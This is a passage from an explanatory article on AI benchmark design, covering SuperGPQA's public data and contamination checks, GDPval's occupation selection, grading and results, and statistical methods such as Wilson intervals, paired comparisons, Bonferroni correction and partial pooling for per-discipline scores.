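| Questions | 12,032 | 1,094 | 26,529 |
| Smallest subject units | 14 | 108 | 285 |
| Average questions per unit | 859 | 10 | 93 |
| Options per question | up to 10 | 6 | 9.67 on average |

MMLU-Pro can measure accuracy precisely in each of its 14 domains, but the domains are broad. R-Bench covers many more subjects but averages only about ten questions in each, with a maximum of 50, so scores for single subjects would be very uncertain. SuperGPQA has the most subjects and still averages 93 questions in each, though many have only 50.

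R-Bench also has a narrower purpose, which is to test reasoning. Guo and colleagues had experts reject questions that required only memory, then removed every question on which o1 used fewer than 2,000 tokens, or word pieces, of reasoning. This filter makes the test demanding but ties its difficulty to one model, and long reasoning may reflect a tedious problem rather than a deep one. On the remaining questions, o1 scored 69.0%, and GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 30.4% to 68.3% depending on the field.

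All three sets test whether a model can recognise the right answer in a list of options, so a high score in law or civil engineering doesn't show that it can write a legal opinion or design a bridge.

### What "held out" can mean for public questions

Anyone can download SuperGPQA's questions and answers. According to EvalScope's *SuperGPQA*, a guide to running the test with the EvalScope software, the data comes as a single set labelled "train". A developer who collects training sets automatically could therefore include the questions by accident, even though they are meant for testing.

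Some researchers have deliberately used SuperGPQA questions for training. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) describes a dataset drawn from SuperGPQA and five other test sets. Its builders kept 11,842 questions, assigned 9,476 of them to training, and produced each question in four formats with three wordings per format. Training on this data could expose a model to reworded or reformatted SuperGPQA questions that a filter searching for the original text would miss.

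There is little sign so far that pretrained models have memorised SuperGPQA word for word. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four pretrained models on 20 test sets. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. They counted a leak only if the model wrote out another test question that was not in the prompt, in full and with its options and correct answer.

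The leaked share of SuperGPQA was 0.0% in three models and below 0.1% (fewer than 27 questions) in the fourth, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. The same model reproduced 34.6% of GPQA, a smaller set of graduate science questions, and 96.3% of HumanEval, so the method can detect heavy leakage.

But the experiment would miss reworded questions and any that a model had learned too weakly to recite. It also can't detect questions that developers added during later tuning, because the researchers tested pretrained models.

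A model from before SuperGPQA's release in 2025 can't have been trained on the finished test, but it could have been trained on the textbooks and websites that the questions came from. The errors that models shared with exercise websites show that some of this material was in their training data.

For a released model, "held out" therefore usually means only that its developer tried to keep SuperGPQA's questions, not its subjects, out of the training data.

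Researchers who control the tuning can hold out a whole subject, as Huan and colleagues did by tuning only on mathematics. For example, they could leave veterinary medicine out of their tuning data and compare the model's scores on the 50 veterinary questions before and after tuning, using the same prompt. Holding out several related subfields together would give them more questions and a better chance of detecting a small change.

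## GDPval: work tasks from many occupations, graded by people in them

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, tests models on work from 44 occupations, such as nursing, law and film editing. Professionals wrote the tasks, and others from the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results, graders rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in just under half of cases. By 2026, OpenAI reported 85% for its best model. Both figures combine all the occupations, and the public part of the test has only five tasks per occupation.

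### Choosing occupations from economic statistics

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) takes its taxonomy from official statistics, with sectors in place of fields and occupations in place of disciplines, whereas a language model proposed GLAN-Test's disciplines. GDPval covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, it takes the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. Retail has only four such occupations, so there are 44 in total.

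The researchers identified digital occupations using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. GPT-4o labelled every task as manual or digital. They then weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, and kept occupations that were at least 60% digital.

Some occupations only just reached the 60% needed to qualify. In a revised version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues show the calculation for counter and rental clerks, who scored 63.9%. GPT-4o classified ten of their 16 tasks as digital, including answering the telephone but not greeting customers. Relabelling any one of the ten would have disqualified the occupation. Registered nurses scored 81%, which seems high for such hands-on work but may be because the "digital" label also covered knowledge work in general.

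Economic weight decided which occupations got in, but not how much each one counts. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, so a sector's share of the test can differ greatly from its share of wages:

| Sector | Share of US GDP | Share of the 44 occupations' wages | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical services | 8.1% | 24.8% | 11.4% |
| Health care and social assistance | 7.6% | 19.6% | 11.4% |
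| Retail trade | 6.3% | 19.5% | 9.1% |
| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | 8.7% | 11.4% |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | 6.6% | 11.4% |
| Government | 11.3% | 4.0% | 11.4% |
| Real estate | 13.8% | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Information | 5.4% | 1.2% | 11.4% |

General and operations managers earn a total of $477 billion a year and concierges $1.8 billion, but GDPval has five public tasks for each. An overall GDPval score is therefore an average over occupations and doesn't estimate what share of the economy's work a model could do.

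### Who wrote the tasks

The task writers had at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. OpenAI accepted about a tenth of applicants, mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Each writer turned a piece of their own work into a request, often with reference files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and supplied the finished product, called a deliverable. At least three people reviewed every task, and OpenAI's models flagged possible faults, such as a task that looked too simple.

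The experts estimated that the median public task would take a professional five hours. The mean is less clear, since Patwardhan and colleagues give 6.7 hours in one place and 9.5 in another.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and kept the other 1,100 private.

### One task from request to grade

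Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, an independent company's version of the test, shows one of the public tasks for audio and video technicians. The model takes the role of a touring band's sound technician and must draw a one-page stage plan for the venues. The request describes what each of the five musicians plays, sings into and needs to hear. The plan must be a PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom, an icon for every microphone, amplifier and monitor speaker, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top.

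The bass player stands "stage right", which means on the right of a performer facing the audience. With the audience at the bottom of the page, stage right is on the left of the drawing. A model could produce a good-looking plan with the bass on the wrong side, and an experienced technician would probably notice at once.

In OpenAI's first tests, each model produced three deliverables per task. Three graders from the occupation, who had the request and any reference files, compared each deliverable with the professional's. They judged the model's work better, as good or worse, and explained why. If a model's stage plans won two of the nine comparisons, tied one and lost six, its rate of wins or ties on this task would be 3/9, or 33%. The whole public set takes 1,980 comparisons per model, and each comparison took a grader more than an hour on average.

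The graders may sometimes have guessed which deliverable came from a model. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but left the contents unchanged, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name in them.

### First results and the breakdown by sector

Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with wins or ties in 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues list win rates of 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, and 39.0% for GPT-5, released in summer 2025.

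The strongest models nearly matched the professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade. In some other sectors, every model had a low win rate. Results varied in the same way across individual occupations.

Part of this variation may come from the file type a task requires. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude won 14% of comparisons when the deliverable was plain text, but 45% to 48% for PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. GPT-5 won 22% on plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the low rate could reflect the occupations or the format. Win rates also fell as tasks got longer. A low score for a sector could therefore mean that models lack knowledge of the work, or that its tasks are long or in a format models handle poorly.

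The graders' explanations suggest that knowledge often did not decide the grade. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the explanations by type and found factual errors in only 2% to 3% of all samples for each of four models. Missing content and broken formatting were more common. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out a requested deliverable in 7.8% of samples, and Grok 4 broke the formatting in 8.2%.

The researchers also wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work, convert its files to images and look at them before submitting. They report that this prompt raised the win rate by 5 points, though it included nothing specific to any occupation.

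### Results in 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives overall rates of wins or ties for six models:

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

If these scores come from the 220 public tasks, each has a standard error of up to about 3 points, so the order of the first five is uncertain. OpenAI published no GDPval result for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

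Artificial Analysis gives newer models the same 220 tasks but uses no human graders. Its version compares models with each other. For each comparison, Artificial Analysis picks one of three model judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. It then turns the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a lead of d points should win a share of

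1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

of its comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, and a lead of nine points means winning just 51% of the time. Against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Artificial Analysis fixed at 1600, Opus 5.5 should win 82%.

These ratings can't show whether a model matches professionals, because the comparison includes no professional's work. They may also be biased toward the judges' own model families, since all three judges have models from their family in the comparison. Using several judges should reduce this bias, but Gemini 3.8 Flash always grades tasks with audio or video, so ratings on tasks for film editors or sound technicians could depend heavily on that one judge. Artificial Analysis publishes one overall rating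 per model, so its results, like OpenAI's 2026 table, aren't broken down by occupation.

### How well graders agree

Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. If two graders give H₁ and H₂, their agreement is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

Agreement between two human experts averaged 70.8% over the samples. OpenAI also built an automatic grader from GPT-5, which compares two deliverables using a scoring guide written by experts. Its agreement with human experts was 65.7%.

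The automatic grader agrees with human experts 65.7% of the time, nearly as often as two experts agree with each other. This is weak evidence that it can recognise good work, because high agreement is easy to reach when models usually lose. In the 2025 results given above, graders favoured the three models' work 33% of the time on average. Ignoring ties, two graders who chose at random at that rate would agree in (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 56% of cases. A program that always chose the professional's work would agree with a human in 67%, slightly more than OpenAI's grader. This comparison is rough because the published agreement figure may cover a different mix of models.

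The automated grader agreed less with people when grading OpenAI's more capable models, which the researchers link to models' known preference for their own answers. It also can't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, such as those that need internet access. OpenAI offers it as an experimental service and still recommends human graders.

Human experts also disagree considerably. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's deliverables were when they had lost to the professional's. In 23% of ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better. Another 29% called it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic, and most of the rest found it usable but weaker. A win rate counts all of these losses equally, although a wrong diagnosis does far more harm than a dull slide.

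### Objections and OpenAI's replies

Each GDPval request contains everything the model needs, whereas at work, finding out what a client wants is often part of the job. The model also can't ask questions or revise its draft. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and tested the effect of missing context by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out what was missing. OpenAI plans more interactive tasks.

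Results from a workplace also suggest that GDPval scores overstate how ready models are for a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its own employees, even though older models had matched professionals in four out of five GDPval comparisons. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and the standard were different.

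**GDPval covers only part of each job.** OpenAI excludes physical work and tasks that require private personal data, specialised company software or conversations with other people. A model's score on nursing tasks therefore reflects documents such as care plans, not bedside care. The public tasks cover 208 (14%) of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues count.

GDPval's choice of occupations follows the US economy, so a country with more farming or mining would need a different list. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) consider it a mistake to choose domains by their share of GDP, because they expect AI revenue to be concentrated in a few sectors. Their own test covers 11 domains, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. The best model scored 12% when the test launched.

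That selection makes sense for tracking the most valuable uses of AI. GDPval's rule has an advantage for measuring breadth because it doesn't select occupations by how well, or how profitably, models could do the work.

**Each occupation has few tasks.** OpenAI describes the set as a limited first version and says it is adding more. For now, if a model wins about half its comparisons, its win rate in a single occupation has a standard error between 7 points (if the nine verdicts on a task are independent) and 22 points (if they always agree). Even the full 30 tasks would leave a standard error of up to 9 points.

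OpenAI runs GDPval and sells some of the models it tests. Blind grading reduces the risk of bias, no author served as a grader, and a competitor's model came first in the initial results. But the researchers ran other companies' models in those companies' own apps, which handled files better than their programming interfaces, and ran OpenAI's models in a separate set-up with web search and extra software. It is unclear which models this favoured.

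### Private tasks and unknown training data

The private tasks protect against a developer copying the test into its training data. When OpenAI tested the first models, even the 220 public tasks were unpublished, but developers have since had time to collect them. Running newer models on both parts would help reveal contamination, because a model trained on the public tasks should score higher on them, relative to its score on the private tasks, than other models do.

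Other test builders keep tasks private too. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in September that private material now made up 40% of the weight in its overall index of model ability, double the previous share. In one physics test, only the solutions are private. The company's current index leaves out its version of GDPval, whose tasks are all public. A drawback of private tasks is that outsiders can't check them for faulty questions.

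Keeping part of a test set private also doesn't stop its owner from training on it. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training an experimental version of GPT-5 further to see whether it could improve on GDPval. It did improve, but OpenAI gives no details of the training data. If that data included GDPval tasks, or new ones by the same writers, the improvement might not extend to other work.

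Keeping the tasks private holds out the specific requests, but developers can still train a model on the same occupations, because O*NET is public and any company can hire pharmacists to write practice tasks. If a new model matched or beat the professional in 85% of comparisons on the pharmacists' tasks, that would be good evidence, within the limits of so few tasks, that it can produce the documents pharmacists need when someone has spelled out the request. It would not show whether the model learned to do this from pharmacy tasks or generalized from other work.

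Some of the skills that raise GDPval scores probably carry over from one occupation to another, since checking a PDF for cut-off text is the same task in a pharmacy and a law firm. Measuring how much they carry over would take a controlled experiment that left every health occupation out of the tuning data.

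## How much a score for one discipline can tell

A model that could answer 70% of all possible radiology questions might easily score 60% or 80% on a test with only 50 of them, the number GLAN-Test has in each discipline. Comparing models question by question reduces this uncertainty, and so does using a model's results in other disciplines. Across large collections of models, those that do well in one discipline mostly do well in the rest, so even an exact score for one discipline may add little to what the other scores show. Short tests are therefore good at ranking models of very different ability, but they can miss how tuning changes a model's performance in a single discipline.

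### Intervals for 50 questions

If a model scores 70% on 50 questions, the standard error is about 6.5 points, and the usual 95% interval is slightly too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* reports a simulation in which the usual intervals for 100 questions contained the true accuracy in only 92.5% of cases.

The Wilson interval came much closer to 95% in the same simulation. For a share p of n questions and z = 1.96, it runs between

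(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

If a model answers 35 of 50 questions correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 56% to 81%. If it answers all 50 correctly, the interval runs from 93% to 100%, whereas the usual formula gives a standard error of zero.

Both intervals assume that the questions are independent, which is doubtful when several come from the same textbook chapter or class session. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much such dependence can affect scores, using school mathematics problems generated from templates that each produce many versions of one problem. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small model on them. The score typically varied by 2.7 points from draw to draw when every problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. In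 the ten-template case, intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score about half the time.

A standard formula gives the approximate size of the effect. If each source supplies m questions, and a share ρ of the variation in results lies between sources, the squared standard error grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Versions of the same template are nearly the same question, so ρ was high, at 0.74. It was typically 0.03 for programming tasks grouped by the software project they came from. For questions grouped by textbook, ρ is probably somewhere in between. If a discipline's 50 questions came from five books, ten from each, and ρ were 0.1, the standard error would rise from 6.5 to 8.9 points.

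Test builders can't estimate ρ from a discipline that draws on a single source, because they have nothing to compare it with. Qiu suggests using results from earlier models instead. For the programming tasks, results from ten earlier models were enough to predict the typical increase in error to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

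Readers usually want to know which of two models is better, and for that they can use the fact that both answered the same questions. Suppose Model A gets 35 of 50 questions right and Model B gets 30, with this overlap:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 27 | 8 |
| A wrong | 3 | 12 |

If the two models had answered different sets of questions, the standard error of A's 10-point lead would be √(6.5² + 6.9²) ≈ 9.5 points, where 6.5 and 6.9 are the standard errors of the two models' scores. Part of that error comes from the chance that one model got an easier set. Both models got the same set here, so that part cancels out.

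A paired comparison takes the difference between the models on each question and calculates the standard error of the average difference. Miller shows that this equals

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' results on the same questions. In the example r is 0.53, and the standard error falls to 6.5 points. Getting the same precision without pairing would take more than twice as many questions.

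Even so, A's lead could be chance. The interval for the lead runs from about −3 to 23 points, which includes zero. A sign test on the 11 questions where the models differ is also consistent with chance (p ≈ 0.23).

Pairing helps more when the models tend to miss the same questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six open models of similar size on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Pairing cut the standard error of the difference between two models' scores from about 1.6 points to 1.3. The reduction should be larger when researchers compare a model before and after tuning, since the two versions probably give the same answer to most questions.

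Asking each question several times also helps if a model's answers vary between attempts. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that a 198-question test could reliably detect fell from 13 points to less than 8 when each model answered every question ten times instead of once. Repetition doesn't remove the error from having chosen these 198 questions rather than others.

### 126 comparisons at once

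Suppose two models are equally good in all 126 of GLAN-Test's disciplines. A significance test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference in one comparison out of 20, so the expected number of false differences is

126 × 0.05 = 6.3.

The chance of finding at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95¹²⁶, or 99.8%. About three false differences would favour each model, and a reader could easily invent a reason why one model was better at dentistry and the other at logic.

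The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, leaving 0.04% for each discipline. With a paired standard error of 6.5 points, this raises the lead needed in a discipline from about 13 points to 23. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It tests the clearest difference at the Bonferroni threshold and each one after that at a slightly easier threshold, stopping at the first that fails.

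Mandujano Reyes shows the effect of these corrections on comparisons between models, which involve the same arithmetic. Among the 15 pairs formed by six models, five differed significantly before correction and three after correction with either method. In a simulation of four equally good models, at least one of the six pairs showed a false difference in 19% of runs without correction and in 4% with Bonferroni's.

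The 19% is lower than the 26% expected from six independent comparisons because each model appears in several pairs. Comparisons between the same two models in different disciplines are closer to independent because each discipline has separate questions, so the 99.8% estimate should be nearly right.

Another way to check a breakdown is to split the questions into random halves, since a real pattern of strengths should appear in both. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, did this for 33 models on six groups of MMLU subjects, with 250 questions in each group. The score measured how well a model's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Across models, overall scores from the two halves correlated at 0.87, but a single model's six-group profiles from the two halves typically correlated at only 0.16.

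This score depends heavily on the few questions a model gets wrong, typically 20 per group, so accuracy profiles may be more stable. But a discipline with 50 questions has much less data than one of Cacioli's groups.

### Partial pooling

Chance alone can make a model look stronger in some disciplines than in others. If its true accuracy were 70% in every discipline, its scores in 126 disciplines with 50 questions each would typically range from about 52% to 86%. The lowest and highest scores in a breakdown are therefore likely to be too extreme, and the model would probably score closer to its overall average on new questions in those disciplines.

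Partial pooling corrects for this by pulling each discipline's score towards the model's overall mean. The weight on the discipline's own score is

w = t²/(t² + s²/n),

where t is the true spread between disciplines, s² is the variance of the result on a single question and n is the number of questions. The rest of the weight, 1 − w, goes to the overall mean. The term s²/n is the square of the standard error, so a score with a large error gets little weight.

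Suppose the true spread is 5 points and the standard error is 6.5 points. Then

w = 25/(25 + 42) ≈ 0.37.

If a model scores 50% in radiology and 70% overall, the pooled estimate for radiology is 0.37 × 50 + 0.63 × 70, or about 63%. The typical error of this estimate is about 4 points, compared with 6.5 for the radiology score alone. If radiology had 706 questions, as physical chemistry does in SuperGPQA, the weight on its own score would be 0.89 and the estimate would be about 52%.

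The weight is also the expected correlation between a model's discipline scores on two separate tests of this size. With a weight of 0.37, a discipline's rank on the first test would poorly predict its rank on the second.

The scores provide an estimate of the true spread. If the standard deviation of the 126 scores is 8.2 points, their variance is about 67. Subtracting the 42 expected from chance leaves 25, so the estimated true standard deviation is about 5 points.

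In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024), Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues tested a version of this method on four small models and a range of question sets, including MMLU. They pulled each topic's score towards a prediction based on features such as the topic and the model's confidence, using the same formula for the weight. They drew small samples, sometimes with only ten questions on a topic, and compared the resulting estimates with scores on the full sets.

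On the multiple-choice sets, the pooled estimates had a mean squared error about 30% lower than the raw topic averages, so their typical error was about 16% lower. Their 95% intervals were 20% narrower on average, though some contained the true score slightly less than 95% of the time. Pooling did worse than raw averages on the text-generation tasks in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection, where predictions from other topics were very poor.

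Pooling can obscure the effects of tuning. If tuning really had cut the radiology score to 50%, the pooled estimate of 63% would hide most of the drop. Pooling reduces the average error over all disciplines but increases the error in the few that are unusual. A developer should therefore look at both the unpooled score and the pooled estimate. A large gap between them is a reason to write more radiology questions.

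More elaborate multilevel models reduce this problem by pooling related disciplines. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes sharing information among the subdomains of a domain but not between domains, so the estimate for radiology would move towards those for other medical subjects rather than towards the one for law. *DEPART* (2026), a study of scores in different languages, separates how hard a language is for all models from any extra difficulty it poses for a particular model. The same split would help with disciplines, because a low score in radiology may only mean that the radiology questions are difficult.

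### The case for short tests

If a model's results in other disciplines can improve the estimate for radiology, those results might replace the radiology questions altogether. The main evidence comes from large tables of models' scores on different tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores of 84 models on 133 tests, which cover 23% of the possible pairs of model and test. They hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest.

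Their method first rescales the scores so that differences near 0% and 100% count for more. It then predicts the score of model m on test b as

overall level + offset for m + offset for b + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are two numbers that describe the model and v₁ and v₂ are two that describe the test. Adding more numbers made the predictions worse. Scores on just five tests, including MMLU-Pro and a set of graduate science questions, predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. Half the predictions were therefore further off than that.

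Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked for factors, hidden quantities that explain why scores rise and fall together. In the parts of the table with no gaps, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation among models. But those parts are small. One has 13 tests but only six models, and after subtracting averages, five factors would explain all the variation among six models. The two-factor result is therefore weaker evidence than the successful predictions.

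Most other analyses also find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that it explained 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten tests, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that it explained 79%. An older analysis of 29 models found three factors, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension still correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling.

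Zeng and Papailiopoulos also cite Burnham (2025), who analysed the scores behind the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI. Burnham found one factor for general ability and another that depended on which company had made the model. The second factor suggests that a company's training choices leave a recognisable pattern in its models' strengths.

The correlations are just as high between school and university subjects. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the answers of 4,272 models to questions in 56 MMLU subjects and found a median correlation of 0.916 between two subjects.

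Researchers had already used such regularities to shorten single tests. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes two early methods, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, which both rely on item response theory. This theory gives each model an ability θ and each question two numbers, an easiness d and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a right answer is

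1/(1 + e^−(aθ + d)).

tinyBenchmarks and metabench both fit these numbers to the results of many earlier models. tinyBenchmarks then selects about 100 questions that represent the rest, while metabench selects those that reveal most about ability. A new model answers only the selected questions, and the fitted formula estimates its full score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that metabench kept 3% of the questions in six tests. Scales++, a newer method they cite, doesn't need results from earlier models and cuts the cost of testing by a factor of 18, with an average error of 2.9%.

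### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation across many models depends on how much those models differ overall. Suppose models' general levels have a standard deviation of g points, and each domain adds its own independent deviation of d points. The correlation between two domains is then

g²/(g² + d²).

If general ability varies across models with a standard deviation of g = 15 points, and scores in each domain deviate from it with a standard deviation of d = 5 points, the correlation between scores in two domains is 0.90. A typical model still scores about 5 points above or below its general level in each domain. If the models are similar in general ability, with g = 3, the same deviations give a correlation of only 0.26.

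Xie and colleagues' models ranged from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters, so their general ability varied widely. Larger models tend to do better in every subject, which produces high correlations even if the subjects have little in common. Similarly, taller schoolchildren tend to know more words because they are older, but teaching a child new words doesn't make the child taller. The correlation between law and mathematics scores across models therefore can't be used to predict how tuning a model on mathematics will change its law score.

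Even across this wide range, the models ranked differently in some subjects than they did overall. Xie and colleagues estimated each model's general ability and compared the ranking by ability with the ranking in each subject. The rank correlation was 0.442 for college mathematics, 0.697 for global facts and 0.847 for abstract algebra and machine learning. US foreign policy had only 99 questions but a correlation of 0.985, so a shortage of questions doesn't fully explain the low correlations. Many models may have been close to guessing in the hardest mathematical subjects, which would scramble the ranking.

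For subjects such as nutrition and clinical knowledge, the correlation was 1.000. This doesn't prove that they measure the same thing, because the figure is partly a product of the method. The method pools the subjects' results, pulling each subject's estimates towards the general ability, so subjects that differed only slightly end up almost identical. The raw correlations, which never exceeded 0.991, are better evidence.

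Experiments on single models show changes that such correlations would not suggest. For example, when Hu and colleagues tuned a small model on mathematics, its mathematics score rose but its scores elsewhere fell by 1.8 points. A prediction with a median error of about 4 points is too imprecise to detect a loss that small. It could also miss larger losses if it relied on tests in the subject that had improved.

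Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn against dropping tests just because their scores are predictable, since running a test can still show where a model fails. Their second factor separates programming and long-document tasks from competition mathematics and web searches, rather than strong models from weak ones. They cite evidence that this factor partly reflects how much a model trained on the kind of task in a test.

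### How short tests cope with new and similar models

Short tests rely on patterns in the results of past models, and a new kind of training could break those patterns. So far, the effect on accuracy looks small for ordinary releases. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 newly released models using only data from before each release and five of each model's own scores, with a median error of 4.83 points. This result doesn't show how well the method would work for a model tuned heavily on one unusual subject.

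The method of selecting questions can also remove evidence about a subject. Xie and colleagues' statistical model gave a discrimination of zero to 2,589 MMLU questions, about a fifth of the total, so the answers to them did not affect its estimates. Language models got only 17% of these questions right on average, below the 25% expected from guessing, and stronger models did slightly worse. Some of the questions may have wrong answer keys, and others may mislead models with more knowledge. Zero-discrimination questions were especially common in virology, college chemistry and professional law, so dropping them would change what the scores for those subjects measure.

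Short tests are less reliable at ranking models with similar scores. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how far apart two models' full-test scores must be for a short version to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten MMLU questions, the gap had to be 12.5 points if tinyBenchmarks chose the questions and 20 if they were chosen at random. With 500 questions, it was 2 points for both methods. From about 250 questions, random selection did about as well as the specialised methods.

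In a comparison of 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters each, most scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro, and 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. No method tested could reliably rank those pairs with 25 questions. Even 1,000 questions were generally not enough for the 21% of pairs within 2 points of each other. Developers face the same problem when they choose between tuned versions of one model, where the differences are small and a short test is most tempting.

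Ranking two models correctly 80% of the time is also a lenient standard. It requires a true gap of only 0.84 standard errors, whereas detecting a gap 80% of the time with a significance test at the 5% level requires one of 2.8 standard errors. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the stricter standard requires about 11 times as many questions.

None of these studies tuned a model on one domain and then checked whether a short test detected the change in another. Yauney and colleagues come closest, because the similar models they compared differ partly in their tuning, but they used overall scores.

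### Choosing the questions and groups in advance

Test builders can decide how many questions to write by first deciding how small a difference they want to detect. Miller's formula for a paired comparison is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ²,

where δ is the difference and v is the variance of the per-question differences between the two models. The two constants set a 5% risk of a false difference and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The earlier example, where A and B differed on 11 of 50 questions, gives v = 0.21 and these numbers:

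| Difference to detect | Questions per discipline | Total for 126 disciplines |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 41 | 5,200 |
| 10 points | 165 | 21,000 |
| 5 points | 660 | 83,000 |
| 3 points | 1,830 | 231,000 |

Miller's example needs only 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points, because it assumes continuous scores and no randomness in the answers. With right-or-wrong scoring, the smallest difference that a test the size of GLAN-Test could reliably detect in a single discipline is nearly 20 points. Correcting for 126 comparisons would further multiply the number of questions needed by about 2.4.

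Combining related disciplines takes much less work. GLAN-Test has about 1,600 questions in its 32 medicine and health disciplines. With the same variance, that many right-or-wrong questions could be enough to detect a difference of about 3 points in the combined health score. Reporting eight fields instead of 126 disciplines would also cut the expected number of false differences from 6.3 to 0.4.

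Builders need to choose these groups before they see any results. Otherwise someone who notices a low score in radiology can group it with other disciplines that also scored low, and the group will seem to confirm the weakness. With 126 disciplines, there are 7,875 possible pairs, not counting larger groups.

Disciplines that seem to belong in the same group may still have little in common. Cacioli found that MMLU subjects in the same group were no more alike in their confidence scores than subjects in different groups. Test builders could use older models' results to check whether scores for the disciplines in a group tend to rise and fall together, then keep the groups unchanged for new models.

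For each discipline, builders should report a Wilson interval along with the number of questions and the number of sources. They should also publish whether each model got each question right, as SuperGPQA does. Readers can then make paired comparisons, which they can't do from two percentages.

A builder who can't collect 660 questions in every discipline could test in two stages. The first would use 50 questions per discipline to find, say, ten that look weak. The second would ask 660 new questions in each of those ten, or 6,600 in total. The questions have to be new because a discipline chosen for its low score probably scored low partly by chance, and reusing the old questions would bias its second score downward.
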